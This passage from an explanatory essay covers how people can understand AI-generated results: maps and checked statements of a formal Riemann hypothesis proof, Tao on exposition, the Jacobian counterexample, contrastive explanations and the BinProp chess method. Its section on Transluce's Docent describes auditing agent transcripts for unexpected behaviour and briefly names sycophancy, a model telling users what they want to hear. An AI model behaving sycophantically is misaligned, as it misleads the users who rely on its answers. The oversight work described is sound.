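Sorting mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose all of a proof's files belonged to one field and the program misfiled one in ten at random. A link would appear to stay within the field only if the program had sorted both files correctly, so about 19% of links (1 − 0.9²) would appear to cross fields. The 29% is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The ranking of the five proofs is a little more reliable because all five went through similar sorting, but Zador sorted two of them more roughly than the others.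 The Riemann code also includes a great deal of established theory that Mathlib lacked. A proof in a field that Mathlib already covers can leave such background out of its own files, so it will look narrower.

The map cannot distinguish a surprising connection between two fields from routine use of a standard tool. It also cannot show how Claude found the proof, because it covers only the finished result. Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov. But Maier reports that Alpöge traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which had settled the analogous question for curves over finite fields. Starting from a known analogy does not sound much like brute force, though an enormous search may well have followed. Zador warns readers that the map's author is not a mathematician and that programs generated the whole map.

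### The lines a person must still judge

As with any proof in Lean, people must still judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. *Lean Atlas*, a paper on formal proofs written by AI, uses the term "semantic hallucination" for a proof that passes the checker but expresses the wrong thing. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* sets out everything a person has to read to judge this for the Riemann proof: 19 lines of statements, or 24 with the list of axioms.

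In Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, a zero s must have real part ½ if s is neither a negative even number nor 1. *The Twenty Lines* removes or loosens one condition at a time in this statement and in the statements about L-functions. Lean checks each of the page's claims about the effect.

| Condition changed | Effect on the statement |
|---|---|
| Remove "s is not a negative even number" | It becomes false, since ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½ |
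| Remove "s is not 1" | It stays equivalent to the original |
| For L-functions, allow a real part of exactly 0 as well as those between 0 and 1 | It becomes false, since some L-functions have genuine zeros there |

The second row is unusual because the zeta function has no value at 1, where it goes to infinity, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction gives ζ(1) the value (γ − log 4π)/2, about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant. If this arbitrary value had been zero, a statement without the condition would have been trivially false, and impossible to prove formally, for reasons unrelated to prime numbers.

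A reader who works through this page learns what Alpöge and Claude proved and why each condition is there, but not why the hypothesis is true. The twenty lines are also short only because they rely on names with long definitions, such as Mathlib's name for the zeta function. The original proof and the shorter editions use different versions of Mathlib, and Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland's warning that nobody has formally checked that the statements are equivalent in both. The page's own 32 small theorems about the statements pass in either version, which is reassuring but does not prove that the statements are equivalent.

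### Marking the source and status of every claim

Maps of a proof mix claims with very different support. "The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms" comes from a program that anyone can run again, while "These files carry out the third step of the argument" may come from somebody's partial reading. When a map prints both in the same type, the second looks as well supported as the first, and no expert knows the whole proof well enough to catch the mistake.

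The treemap handles one such case well. It lets the reader highlight the files for each step in Alpöge's timeline. The matches come from a guide by a GitHub user, who searched the code and read parts of it. A full dot means the user clearly found the step, a half-filled dot means the names and position fit, and an empty dot means the evidence is weak. A reader can start with the full dots and treat the empty ones as suggestions.

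Sutherland's table of checks, last updated on the evening of the release, needed more labels than "pass" and "fail". Some kernels were still running, and two older versions of checkers could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Sutherland explained that this was not a rejection. If the table had used only ticks and crosses, a reader might have concluded that two checkers had found an error.

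Rubinstein applies the same principle in a 265-page working guide, written with three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses. It proves none of the thirteen outright, and it identifies the inputs it takes from the Lean code, so a reader knows where the written argument relies on the computer check.

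Status marks go out of date, so they need a time as well as a source. The atlas records that two independent kernels had accepted the full proof by 23:51 UTC on 20 November. By 26 November six kernels had accepted the compact edition, which did not exist when the atlas recorded that status. Because the atlas gives the time and links to a fixed version of the code, its note is still correct. An undated note, "checked by two kernels", would have left readers wondering about the other kernels.

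### Records of AI agents' work

Drill-down matters just as much for the transcripts of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. A transcript records everything the agent did. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Someone who wants to know why an agent keeps failing may have many transcripts to get through.

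*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Transluce, an AI research organisation, that uses language models to search transcripts for broken tasks and unexpected behaviour. Docent found that an agent built on GPT-4o kept calling software packages that were missing from its test environment. *Introducing Docent* reports that adding the packages raised the share of tasks the agent solved on InterCode, a set of interactive coding problems, from 68.6% to 78%. This strongly supports the diagnosis, because the researchers acted on it and measured the effect. However, the experiment compared two versions of the test environment, so it does not show whether Docent finds such faults more reliably than a person using text search. Docent also found a transcript in which GPT-4o, after repeated failures, produced nonsense about "chestnut facts", which few people would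 have thought to search for.

By 2026, Transluce had made the analysis itself open to inspection. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a language model reads each transcript separately and answers one question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that do not exist. A later step groups the answers by cause. According to *A framework for verifiable analysis of AI behavior*, the user can see every query with a table of its results, and claims from the reading steps cite specific items.

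Transluce warns that each step can cite only what it received directly, a limit that matters for any layered document. If one step summarises the transcripts and the next groups the summaries, the groups cite the summaries, not the transcripts. Suppose that in 30 transcripts the first step mistakes a deliberate test for a missing-file failure. The second step could then report a cluster of 30 missing-file failures with accurate citations. The user would have to go down two levels, to the transcripts, to see the error. Singha Roy and colleagues' research reports had a similar weakness, because each citation supported part of a claim but none established the whole.

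Labels for behaviour are also less settled than labels for fields of mathematics. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* notes that people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy, roughly a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Docent turns an informal description of a behaviour into a detailed rubric, a written procedure for deciding each case. Under the instructions in Transluce's *Docent Agent*, users define "prevalent" and "actionable" before the agent sorts failures into ever finer groups. Readers can learn little from a count of sycophantic transcripts without the rubric, so ideally it should be one click away.

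### Patterns that come from the layout

A plot can mislead even when its data and labels are correct. Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations*, give an example from a model that predicts how patients' diabetes will progress. A scatter plot showed one dot per patient, with blood pressure on one axis and its effect on the prediction on the other. Judging by eye, a user concluded that blood pressure raised the prediction for most patients, but the way the dots overlapped and scattered had created a false impression. A second plot of the same data spread the dots out so that the area they covered reflected their number, and it showed that blood pressure lowered the prediction more often than it raised it.

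The researchers also ran a preliminary online study with 25 people. When participants had failed to notice from the first picture that a statement was wrong, the improved display helped them find the mistake 56% of the time. That is encouraging for such a simple remedy, but participants still missed many of the errors. The study was small and relied partly on participants' own ratings.

Maps of large proofs are at least as prone to this problem. In a treemap, files from different directories touch only because the packing method put them side by side. Position is unreliable on maps like Zador's because at most three points on a flat surface can all be equally far from one another. If twelve fields were all equally related, any flat map would still draw some pairs closer together than others, and readers would naturally assume those pairs were more closely related.

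A mapmaker can test whether a map's clusters reflect the proof by randomly shuffling the links between items and redrawing the map with the same method. If the shuffled map shows equally striking clusters, the original clusters are not evidence about the proof.

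## Writing up a proof that only a computer has checked

A map helps readers find their way around a long proof, but someone still has to write out the argument in a form that mathematicians can learn from. Terence Tao spoke about this work at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. In the essay based on that lecture, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Tao starts from a simple goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and keeps adding what it leaves out. The result is a process with five stages:

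1. Generation: someone finds a proof.
2. Verification: someone confirms that it is correct.
3. Exposition: someone writes it up clearly enough for other mathematicians to follow.
4. Publication: referees and other mathematicians digest the result and accept it.
5. Canonicalization: the result enters the textbooks, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Verification used to require explanation too, because a referee could check a proof only by following it. Lean removes that need, and the Lean community blog certified the Riemann proof before anyone could explain it. Explaining the proof is now the main obstacle at exposition, and it also delays the two later stages. A referee can't judge the value of an argument that nobody has made readable, and a textbook author has to understand a proof well enough to find a better one.

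Tao expects backlogs at every stage, and some had already formed by August. A database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number of these, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to do so themselves.

Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one where AI can help least. The compact edition of the Riemann proof is some evidence against that last claim, since Claude helped cut the code by more than 99% within days, but the shortest proof isn't necessarily the best suited to a textbook.

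### Write-ups that are too smooth

AI systems write mathematics with almost perfect grammar and formatting. Tao complains that they dwell on trivialities and pass quickly over the most interesting and novel parts of an argument, or even obscure them. They also often fail to relate the result to earlier work, or to give an overview that would help a reader decide whether the argument is worth reading.

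Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that people who worked on the problem had always begun with the same standard moves, while ChatGPT used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply here. An expert reader needed to hear about that formula first. Yet Lichtman, one of the mathematicians who studied the proof, called the raw output "quite poor" and said an expert had to sift through it to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened the proof to bring out the key idea.

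AI write-ups are not always this bad. Tao cites the second batch of First Proof, a test with ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Experts graded the answers of four AI systems on correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that the experts judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Because this result reflects the best of four attempts at each problem, readers can infer little from it about the quality of a typical attempt.

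Tao also argues that more polished writing could make a proof harder to learn from. When people write up a proof, the parts they found difficult usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a sudden change of notation. Tao calls these traces "natural friction", and readers can use them to see where to slow down. Typos and disorganisation are artificial friction, which doesn't help anyone. An AI system that removes both kinds can produce a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from", because the routine steps and the hard ones look equally simple.

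Tao's evidence is his own experience. His essay reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in notes Tao made when he was younger and very frustrated. He came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through such papers. A reader who gave up on Bourgain would describe a different experience, and Tao cites no experiment that compares rough and polished versions of one proof. His underlying claim is still plausible, because if a proof gives every step an equally confident paragraph, the reader can't tell which steps need hours of study.

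An author can say outright which steps are hard, which restores the useful information without the mess. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* does this in a note directly below its summary, headed "Where the difficulty lives", which directs the reader to one estimate about sums over primes. But finding the hard steps takes judgement. The amount of code is a poor guide to difficulty. A log of the AI's failed attempts might be better, but a step that took a model a thousand attempts could be routine for a specialist. Asking a model to add hesitations to a finished text would be worse than useless unless they appeared at the steps that are actually hard.

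Tao also wants authors to describe their false starts, which show readers why the obvious approach fails. AI companies could supply these from their records, but Tao finds current tools, especially proprietary ones, quite opaque about how they solve problems. Tao endorses the Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI and mathematics from June 2026. It asks authors to actively try to find and credit the earlier sources behind a result, and to say so in the publication when they can't.

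### Digesting the Jacobian counterexample

*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Tao's blog What's new, shows what good exposition can add to a result that anyone can check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps that take each point with n complex coordinates to another such point. A map's Jacobian determinant is a function built from its derivatives. Where it is not zero, the map is reversible nearby, meaning that no two points close together land on the same spot. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible.

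In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
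- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A student can confirm this with pen and paper. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the morning after the announcement.

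The calculation shows that the conjecture is false but doesn't explain why such a map should exist. The determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, with 1,329 coefficients that all have to vanish, and three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. This makes the formula look like what Tao calls a "massive miracle". (Tao's post gives 1,299 instead of 1,329, an arithmetical slip, and 120 instead of 360, which counts only one of the three polynomials. Neither error affects the point.)

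Other mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation. Tao rewrote it with little algebraic geometry and as few unexplained coincidences as possible, by building a map from the familiar operation of multiplying polynomials. Multiplying a linear polynomial L = as + bt by a quadratic one Q = cs² + dst + et² gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which can be L, with the product of the other two as Q. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic, so the multiplication is not reversible.

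However, the multiplication can be reversed among pairs close to a given L and Q, provided that L and Q have no root in common and their scale is fixed. The scale matters because doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged. Tao meets both conditions by requiring a quantity called the resultant, a²e − abd + b²c, to equal 1. A small change to the coefficients then moves the roots only slightly, so L's root can't be confused with either of Q's, and the product determines L and Q among nearby pairs.

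The pairs that remain form a four-dimensional space. A counterexample would require this space to be equivalent to ordinary four-dimensional space, and Tao explains that it is not. Polished papers leave out false starts like this one. Keeping only the pairs whose product has an s²t coefficient of 1, which means that ad + bc = 1, fixes the problem. If a is not zero, the two equations determine d and e from a, b and c. If a is zero, they reduce to b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b and c to be 1 and leave d and e free. Tao then finds polynomial coordinates that join the two cases smoothly, so the space is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. In those coordinates, multiplication is Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes.

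Following the coordinates backwards also explains why the three points land on the same spot. Each point corresponds to a way of splitting the cubic t(s − t/2)(s + t/2).

| Point (x, y, z) | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | (s − t/2)(s + t/2) |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | t(s + t/2) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(s + t/2) | −t(s − t/2) |

One step in Tao's account is still not fully explained. Apart from symmetries, Tao could have placed three kinds of condition on the product, and only one kind gives ordinary three-dimensional space. He confirms this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation, so readers know exactly what is not yet understood. They can also ask new questions that the original formula would hardly suggest, such as whether multiplying polynomials of other degrees gives further counterexamples.

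Tao's post explains the result but not how Claude reached it. Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations, so AI can also help people understand a result. The post appeared within about two days of the announcement, partly because the counterexample fits on three lines.

### How far readers have got with the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof is far longer. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first put its unpublished prose version at 250,000 pages but later called that figure a joke, and that the real length is 60,000 pages. Reading it at two minutes a page would take a full working year, though Alpöge expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

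In late November, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Readers already knew the plan of the argument from the illustrated atlas, which also names the tools behind the hard estimate. These include Galois representations and long chains of theta lifts (a theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another). Readers could know which tools the argument uses and still not know why they work together.

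Other readers are writing the argument out in full. *The Riemann Handbook*, an e-book by the GitHub user tamnd, presents the proof as ordinary mathematics instead of code. On 1 December the mathematician Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof at Cambridge, and hundreds of mathematicians packed the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The turnout shows strong demand for an explanation, but it doesn't measure how much of the argument mathematicians now understand. Exposition was under way within two weeks of the release, but acceptance in Tao's sense is bound to take much longer.

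### Whether a proof has to be understood

Many mathematicians think that understanding is the point of their work. Tao quotes the best-known statement of this view, from William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston denied that mathematicians have a quota of theorems to fill and measured their success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". By that measure, the Riemann proof had achieved little on the day of its release. But this is a standard for successful mathematics, and a proof can be valid without meeting it.

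De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that proofs have historically been intelligible and shareable, and needed to be both to justify belief in a theorem. A proof gives what they call non-testimonial reasons, because a reader can in principle check it without trusting anyone. They admit that the proofs people write are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, but mathematicians can still check these proofs because they understand them. The slip in Tao's post is an example, since anyone who follows the argument can correct the number and see that nothing depends on it.

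A computer-checked proof meets part of this standard even if nobody can read it, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a checker on the Riemann code instead of trusting a mathematician's word.

A commenter on the blog Persiflage raises a different difficulty, which is that there may be large parts of the Riemann code that nobody has ever understood. Mathematicians accept the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, even though nobody understands the whole proof. But people wrote that proof, so somebody presumably understood each part at some time.

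The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash instead. Persiflage argues that a proof can now exist without its author understanding it, which was not possible before. Persiflage tells students that understanding is the goal, so the disagreement is about what a correct proof is worth before anyone can explain it.

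A proof that only a computer has checked is still valuable. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis held. The proof lets mathematicians rely on that test, whether or not they know why the hypothesis is true. They can also study the proof, which they couldn't do if Alpöge had withheld it. De Toffoli and Duede are right that a certificate of correctness does not do everything a traditional proof did, but that is a reason to write the explanation rather than to call the result empty.

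Tao's own rule is that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof that no human can properly explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. This conflicts with Persiflage's position less than it seems to, because a journal could refuse the Riemann proof until someone can explain it, while Alpöge's code stays public so that people can learn to explain it.

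## Explaining a choice by comparing it with the alternative

Writing out a whole proof can take experts months, and many readers have a narrower question. A chess player who doubts an engine's move usually has another move in mind and wants to know what is wrong with that one. A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why this rather than that?" by naming a difference between the two. The thing that happened is called the *fact*, and the alternative is called the *foil*.

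### What the comparison leaves out

The right answer depends on the foil, the alternative that the event is compared with. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than last year, but not why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought did not. The Indian government's failure to store food may better explain that difference.

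Lipton's rule is to look for a cause of what happened (the fact) that has no counterpart in the alternative (the foil). The explanation can be short because it omits whatever the two cases share. Suppose a car is belching black smoke. A complete account of the causes would include many things that also keep the car running, and removing one of those might only stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally leaves them out.

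Comparing just two moves greatly reduces the analysis needed in chess, where a player typically has about 35 legal moves. Someone who asks why one move was chosen over another needs only the lines that follow those two moves. If the explanation includes those lines, the person can still inspect the search behind the answer, and there is less of it to check. But the answer does not extend to a third move. In another of Lipton's examples, a sprinter's steroid use explains a win over a rival who took none, but not over a rival who also took them.

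### Which alternative the reader has in mind

People rarely state the foil, the alternative they have in mind when they ask why. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered "because that's where the money is", which explains why he robbed banks rather than other places. The questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything. Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how listeners avoid this mistake. They gave 200 people short stories about everyday events, such as a woman opening a window. Some participants chose the foil they thought a questioner had in mind, and others judged the alternatives in different ways. The best predictor of the chosen foil was what people thought could have happened instead, once they knew the outcome (a correlation of 0.82). The relationship was weaker in three of the four language models tested and absent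 in the fourth. An interface that uses a language model to guess the foil should therefore show the guess, so the reader can correct it.

An explanation seems to help people learn when it compares the AI's choice with a good guess at what they would have chosen. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to pick the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. Some participants read only the case for Pilates, the AI's suggestion. Others read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that Pilates does more for flexibility. Afterwards, everyone chose exercises for new characters without help.

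Participants who had seen the predicted human choice as the foil got 47% right, compared with 39% for those who had seen one-sided explanations and 32% for those who had never had AI help. Those who had seen a randomly chosen foil got 41%, but the difference between predicted and random foils was only marginally significant. The test came straight after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

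In chess, the alternatives can come from Maia, a program that predicts the moves people play. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) uses Maia to add tempting mistakes, along with the replies that refute them, to the explanations used to train a language model.

### How BinProp finds a difference

Explaining a choice between two moves requires finding the difference that matters. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) built a method called BinProp that looks for something that becomes true after the first move but not after the second. BinProp uses only the board positions, whereas Schut and colleagues compared strong and weak lines of play using the internal representations of AlphaZero's network.

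A move's benefit may appear only several moves later, so the chess engine Stockfish plays on from both the better move and the weaker one. It plays at least six plies (a ply is one player's move) and continues until it reaches a quiet position, where no king is in check and no piece is about to be captured. It then explores several good continuations for up to 12 more plies. BinProp keeps 12 positions in which the better move still has its advantage, called positives, and 12 that follow the weaker move, called negatives.

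BinProp describes the difference with *motifs*, short Python programs that take a board and return True or False. For example, a motif can check whether the player to move is ahead in material. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) also represents chess ideas as small programs, but its programs separate the moves beginners played from moves they did not play. They therefore describe how beginners play rather than what makes a position good, which BinProp's motifs are meant to capture.

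BinProp builds its library of motifs in advance. A language model proposes one motif at a time, for 100 rounds, and BinProp runs each on 100,000 positions that are winning for the player to move and 100,000 that are losing. The separation score of a motif f is the difference between two rates:

Δ(f) = (share of winning positions where f is true) − (share of losing positions where f is true)

The player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference (Δ) of 56 percentage points. In this collection, about 92% of the positions where the motif holds are winning (61.5 out of 67). But in 38.5% of the winning positions the player to move is not ahead in material, so the library needs other motifs to explain those. BinProp keeps a motif only if Δ is above one percentage point.

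BinProp also rejects near-duplicates. It calculates how often an existing motif is also true in the winning positions where a new motif is true. If this overlap exceeds 70%, it keeps only the motif with the higher Δ. One proposed motif, about particular imbalances between the pieces, held in 10,870 winning positions. The player to move was ahead in material in all of them, so the overlap was 100%. The proposed motif's Δ was only 9.7 points, so BinProp rejected it.

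To explain a particular move, BinProp checks each motif against four of the positives and four of the negatives. The motif's *fit* is the percentage of these positives on which it is true or the percentage of these negatives on which it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp then ranks the motifs by Δ(f) × fit and returns the top three.

Suppose the material motif is true on three of the four positives and false on all four negatives. Its fit is 75% and its rank score is 0.56 × 0.75 = 0.42. A motif about having two bishops against one might fit all eight boards, but its Δ of 4 points would give it a score of only 0.04. The formula strongly favours motifs that are useful in general, even when another motif matches this move better.

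The last step turns the program's result into English. A script records which facts made the motif true and puts them into set phrases, and a language model rewrites these for readability. For one position, the script recorded that White's bishop on d3 attacks g6 and h7 and White's queen attacks f8, all squares near Black's king, while Black attacks no squares near White's king. A second script checks the piece locations and counts in the rewritten text against the board.

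### Brittle explanations and nearby negatives

Any two sets of boards differ in many ways that don't matter. In one test position, the capture cxd4 kept Black's advantage and Qxb5 lost it. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" was true on the boards that followed cxd4 and false on those that followed Qxb5. It separates the two sets perfectly but explains almost nothing about why Black stands better. Press and Golubev call such explanations *brittle*.

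*Nearby negatives* expose motifs that stay true after the advantage is lost. To make one, Stockfish follows the good move's continuation for several moves, then plays a weaker move that loses the advantage, followed by the opponent's best reply. The resulting board looks much like a positive, where the advantage remains, and shares nearly all of its history. If the motif is a pawn on d6, it still holds on this board because the pawn hasn't moved, so it fails to distinguish the negative from the positive.

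The full test uses 100 positions from master games, in which the best move is worth about a pawn and the alternative clearly less. For each position, the language model is given four positives and four negatives. Press and Golubev then run its motifs on 24 new boards: eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups, so a motif that gets every positive and negative right but every nearby negative wrong scores zero. Averaging would be too lenient, because it would give that motif 67%.

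When Press and Golubev asked language models for general chess ideas, most of the answers were brittle. One motif from Anthropic's Fable 5 required White's queen to be on d1 and Black's on a5. One from Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. Both matched the boards the models had seen, but they also matched every nearby negative and scored zero. A better motif, from GPT-5.5, required an advanced White bishop to attack a square next to Black's king, and scored 87.5%.

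### What the test found

BinProp raised the average score of all eight models.

| Model | Direct prompting | BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% |

DeepSeek's gain is the least certain, with a 95% interval that runs from just below zero to 8.8 points. The other seven are clear.

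Direct prompting also compared good boards with bad ones, using the same positives and negatives, so the comparison alone was not enough to produce a good explanation. BinProp's advantage was a library of ideas that had already separated winning from losing positions in thousands of other games. Checking that a motif fits the move in question also mattered a lot. When Press and Golubev ranked Qwen3.5's motifs by Δ alone, the score fell to 1.6%. The exact ranking formula mattered much less. Choosing at random among Qwen3.5's motifs with a fit of at least 50% scored 17.7%, slightly more than BinProp's own ranking.

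The absolute scores are low. BinProp's best result in chess is below the 35% or so that a program would average by tossing a fair coin for each position. The coin would get about half of each group right on average, but the score is the lowest of the three groups' accuracies, and each group has eight boards. Direct prompting scores far below the coin because its motifs usually give the same answer on a positive and on a similar, nearby negative. Some of BinProp's gain could therefore come from motifs whose answers vary more between similar boards, even if those motifs don't describe chess any better. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several ideas, so a single motif can be true for different reasons on different boards.

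This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Random answers could not pass the Δ filter, because they would be True equally often on winning and losing positions. Press and Golubev also built simple position evaluators from sets of ten motifs and recorded how often each agreed with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better. Sets with higher test scores agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.66. The score does track something real about chess, but a row for random answers would have made the results easier to interpret.

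The method carried over to other games with little change. All eight models improved in Go and shogi. In draughts, seven improved, but Fable 5 fell from 35.5% to 24.1%. Press and Golubev also applied BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37 and found three motifs that hold after it but not after the three best alternatives. They looked only eight plies ahead, so the motifs may describe a real early benefit of the move but cannot explain the stone's use about a hundred moves later.

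### What chess players preferred, and what helped them play

Fifteen titled chess players compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting, without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 judgements. The 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no preference. Two players who judged the same pair chose the same explanation only 63% of the time.

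The preference for BinProp rose to 74.6% on questions where the players were unanimous. Much of that rise comes from counting only unanimous questions. If each player independently had a 60% chance of choosing BinProp, two players who agreed would have chosen it 69% of the time (0.36 out of 0.52). The interval for the unanimous questions also includes 50%.

A reader's preference for an explanation does not show that they learned from it, and naming a feature of a good position may not tell a player how to reach it. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested explanations by having people and language models play chess using them. In their method, a language model writes a plan based on the engine's best moves against several strong replies. The score is the estimated chance of winning from the final position of a puzzle. OpenAI's o3 scored 62%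 without help, 61% with the names of the relevant concepts, such as "fork", and 81% with a plan. A weaker model scored 20% without help, 32% with the names and 58% with a plan.

Cui and colleagues also tested 30 students on puzzles from a chess manual. When the opponent always played the engine's top reply, the students scored 45% unaided, 57% with the manual's own solutions and 60% with the model's plans. When the opponent could pick whichever of three strong replies the student handled worst, they scored 44%, 53% and 51%. The differences between the two kinds of explanation are small, but they suggest that the model's plans were less helpful against replies outside the main line. A contrastive explanation has the same weakness if it follows only one continuation after each move.

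Press and Golubev ran an adapted version of this method through their own test, where it scored 2.4%. This score is weak evidence about the plans, because the test gives credit only for general properties of boards, whereas the plans tell a player what to do next. The reverse experiment, in which people play with BinProp's explanations, would be more informative.

### Changing a picture until the verdict flips

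BinProp explains the engine's result but not the process that produced it. Press and Golubev say their score measures how well a motif distinguishes good positions from bad ones, not whether the motif reproduces the engine's reasoning.

A related method uses counterfactual images to test the model itself. A program changes a picture as little as possible until the model classifies it differently. If smoothing one ragged edge changes a scan's classification from "tumour" to "healthy", that edge affected how the model classified this scan. Buçinca and colleagues point out that people often confuse counterfactual explanations, which change the input, with contrastive ones, which compare two outcomes. The distinction is less clear when only two classifications are possible.

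A nearby negative, a board much like a good one but with a different evaluation, is similar to a counterfactual image. With images, though, a change too faint for a person to see can also flip a model's classification, so designers usually restrict the program to changes that a reader can notice and that leave a realistic picture. The altered picture shows what the model responds to, even if the model is wrong. If the classification flips when the program erases a hospital's label from the corner of a scan, the reader has found a fault in the model but learned nothing about tumours.

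## Finding unfamiliar concepts in a model and teaching them by example

BinProp can find only the differences that its library of motifs covers. A language model proposed those motifs, so they mostly reflect what people have written about chess. To find ideas that people lack, Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's activations, which are the numbers its network computes for each position. Without anyone having to name an idea at any stage, they looked for activation patterns that accompany AlphaZero's plans, discarded most of these patterns, and used the rest to choose puzzles for four grandmasters.

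### From a line of play to a vector

Schut and colleagues began their search with positions from AlphaZero's own games. They compared two versions of the program that differ by 75 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger version would be expected to score about 61%, and kept the positions where the two choose different moves. The differences between the versions reflect what AlphaZero learned late in training, which is more likely to be advanced.

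AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations and settling on one line of play. The tree also contains lines that it explored and rated lower. Feeding the positions of both lines through the network gives two sets of activations: zₜ⁺ for the chosen line after t moves and zₜ⁻ for the rejected one. The researchers then look for a vector v, a list with one weight for each activation. Multiplying every activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a position's score, v·z. The weights come from this problem:

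minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

Here T is the length of the lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the weights with their signs ignored. Schut and colleagues keep this sum small, which forces most of the weights to zero. The resulting vector is *sparse*, meaning it uses only a few activations, and this keeps each concept small.

Suppose a network had only three activations, which were 5, 2 and 7 in the chosen line and 3, 2 and 8 in the rejected one. The second activation doesn't help because it is the same in both. To put the chosen line one point ahead, v could give the third activation a weight of −1 or the first a weight of ½. Using the first activation gives the smaller sum of absolute values, so v is (½, 0, 0). In practice, a margin like this one point is necessary because a vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as printed.

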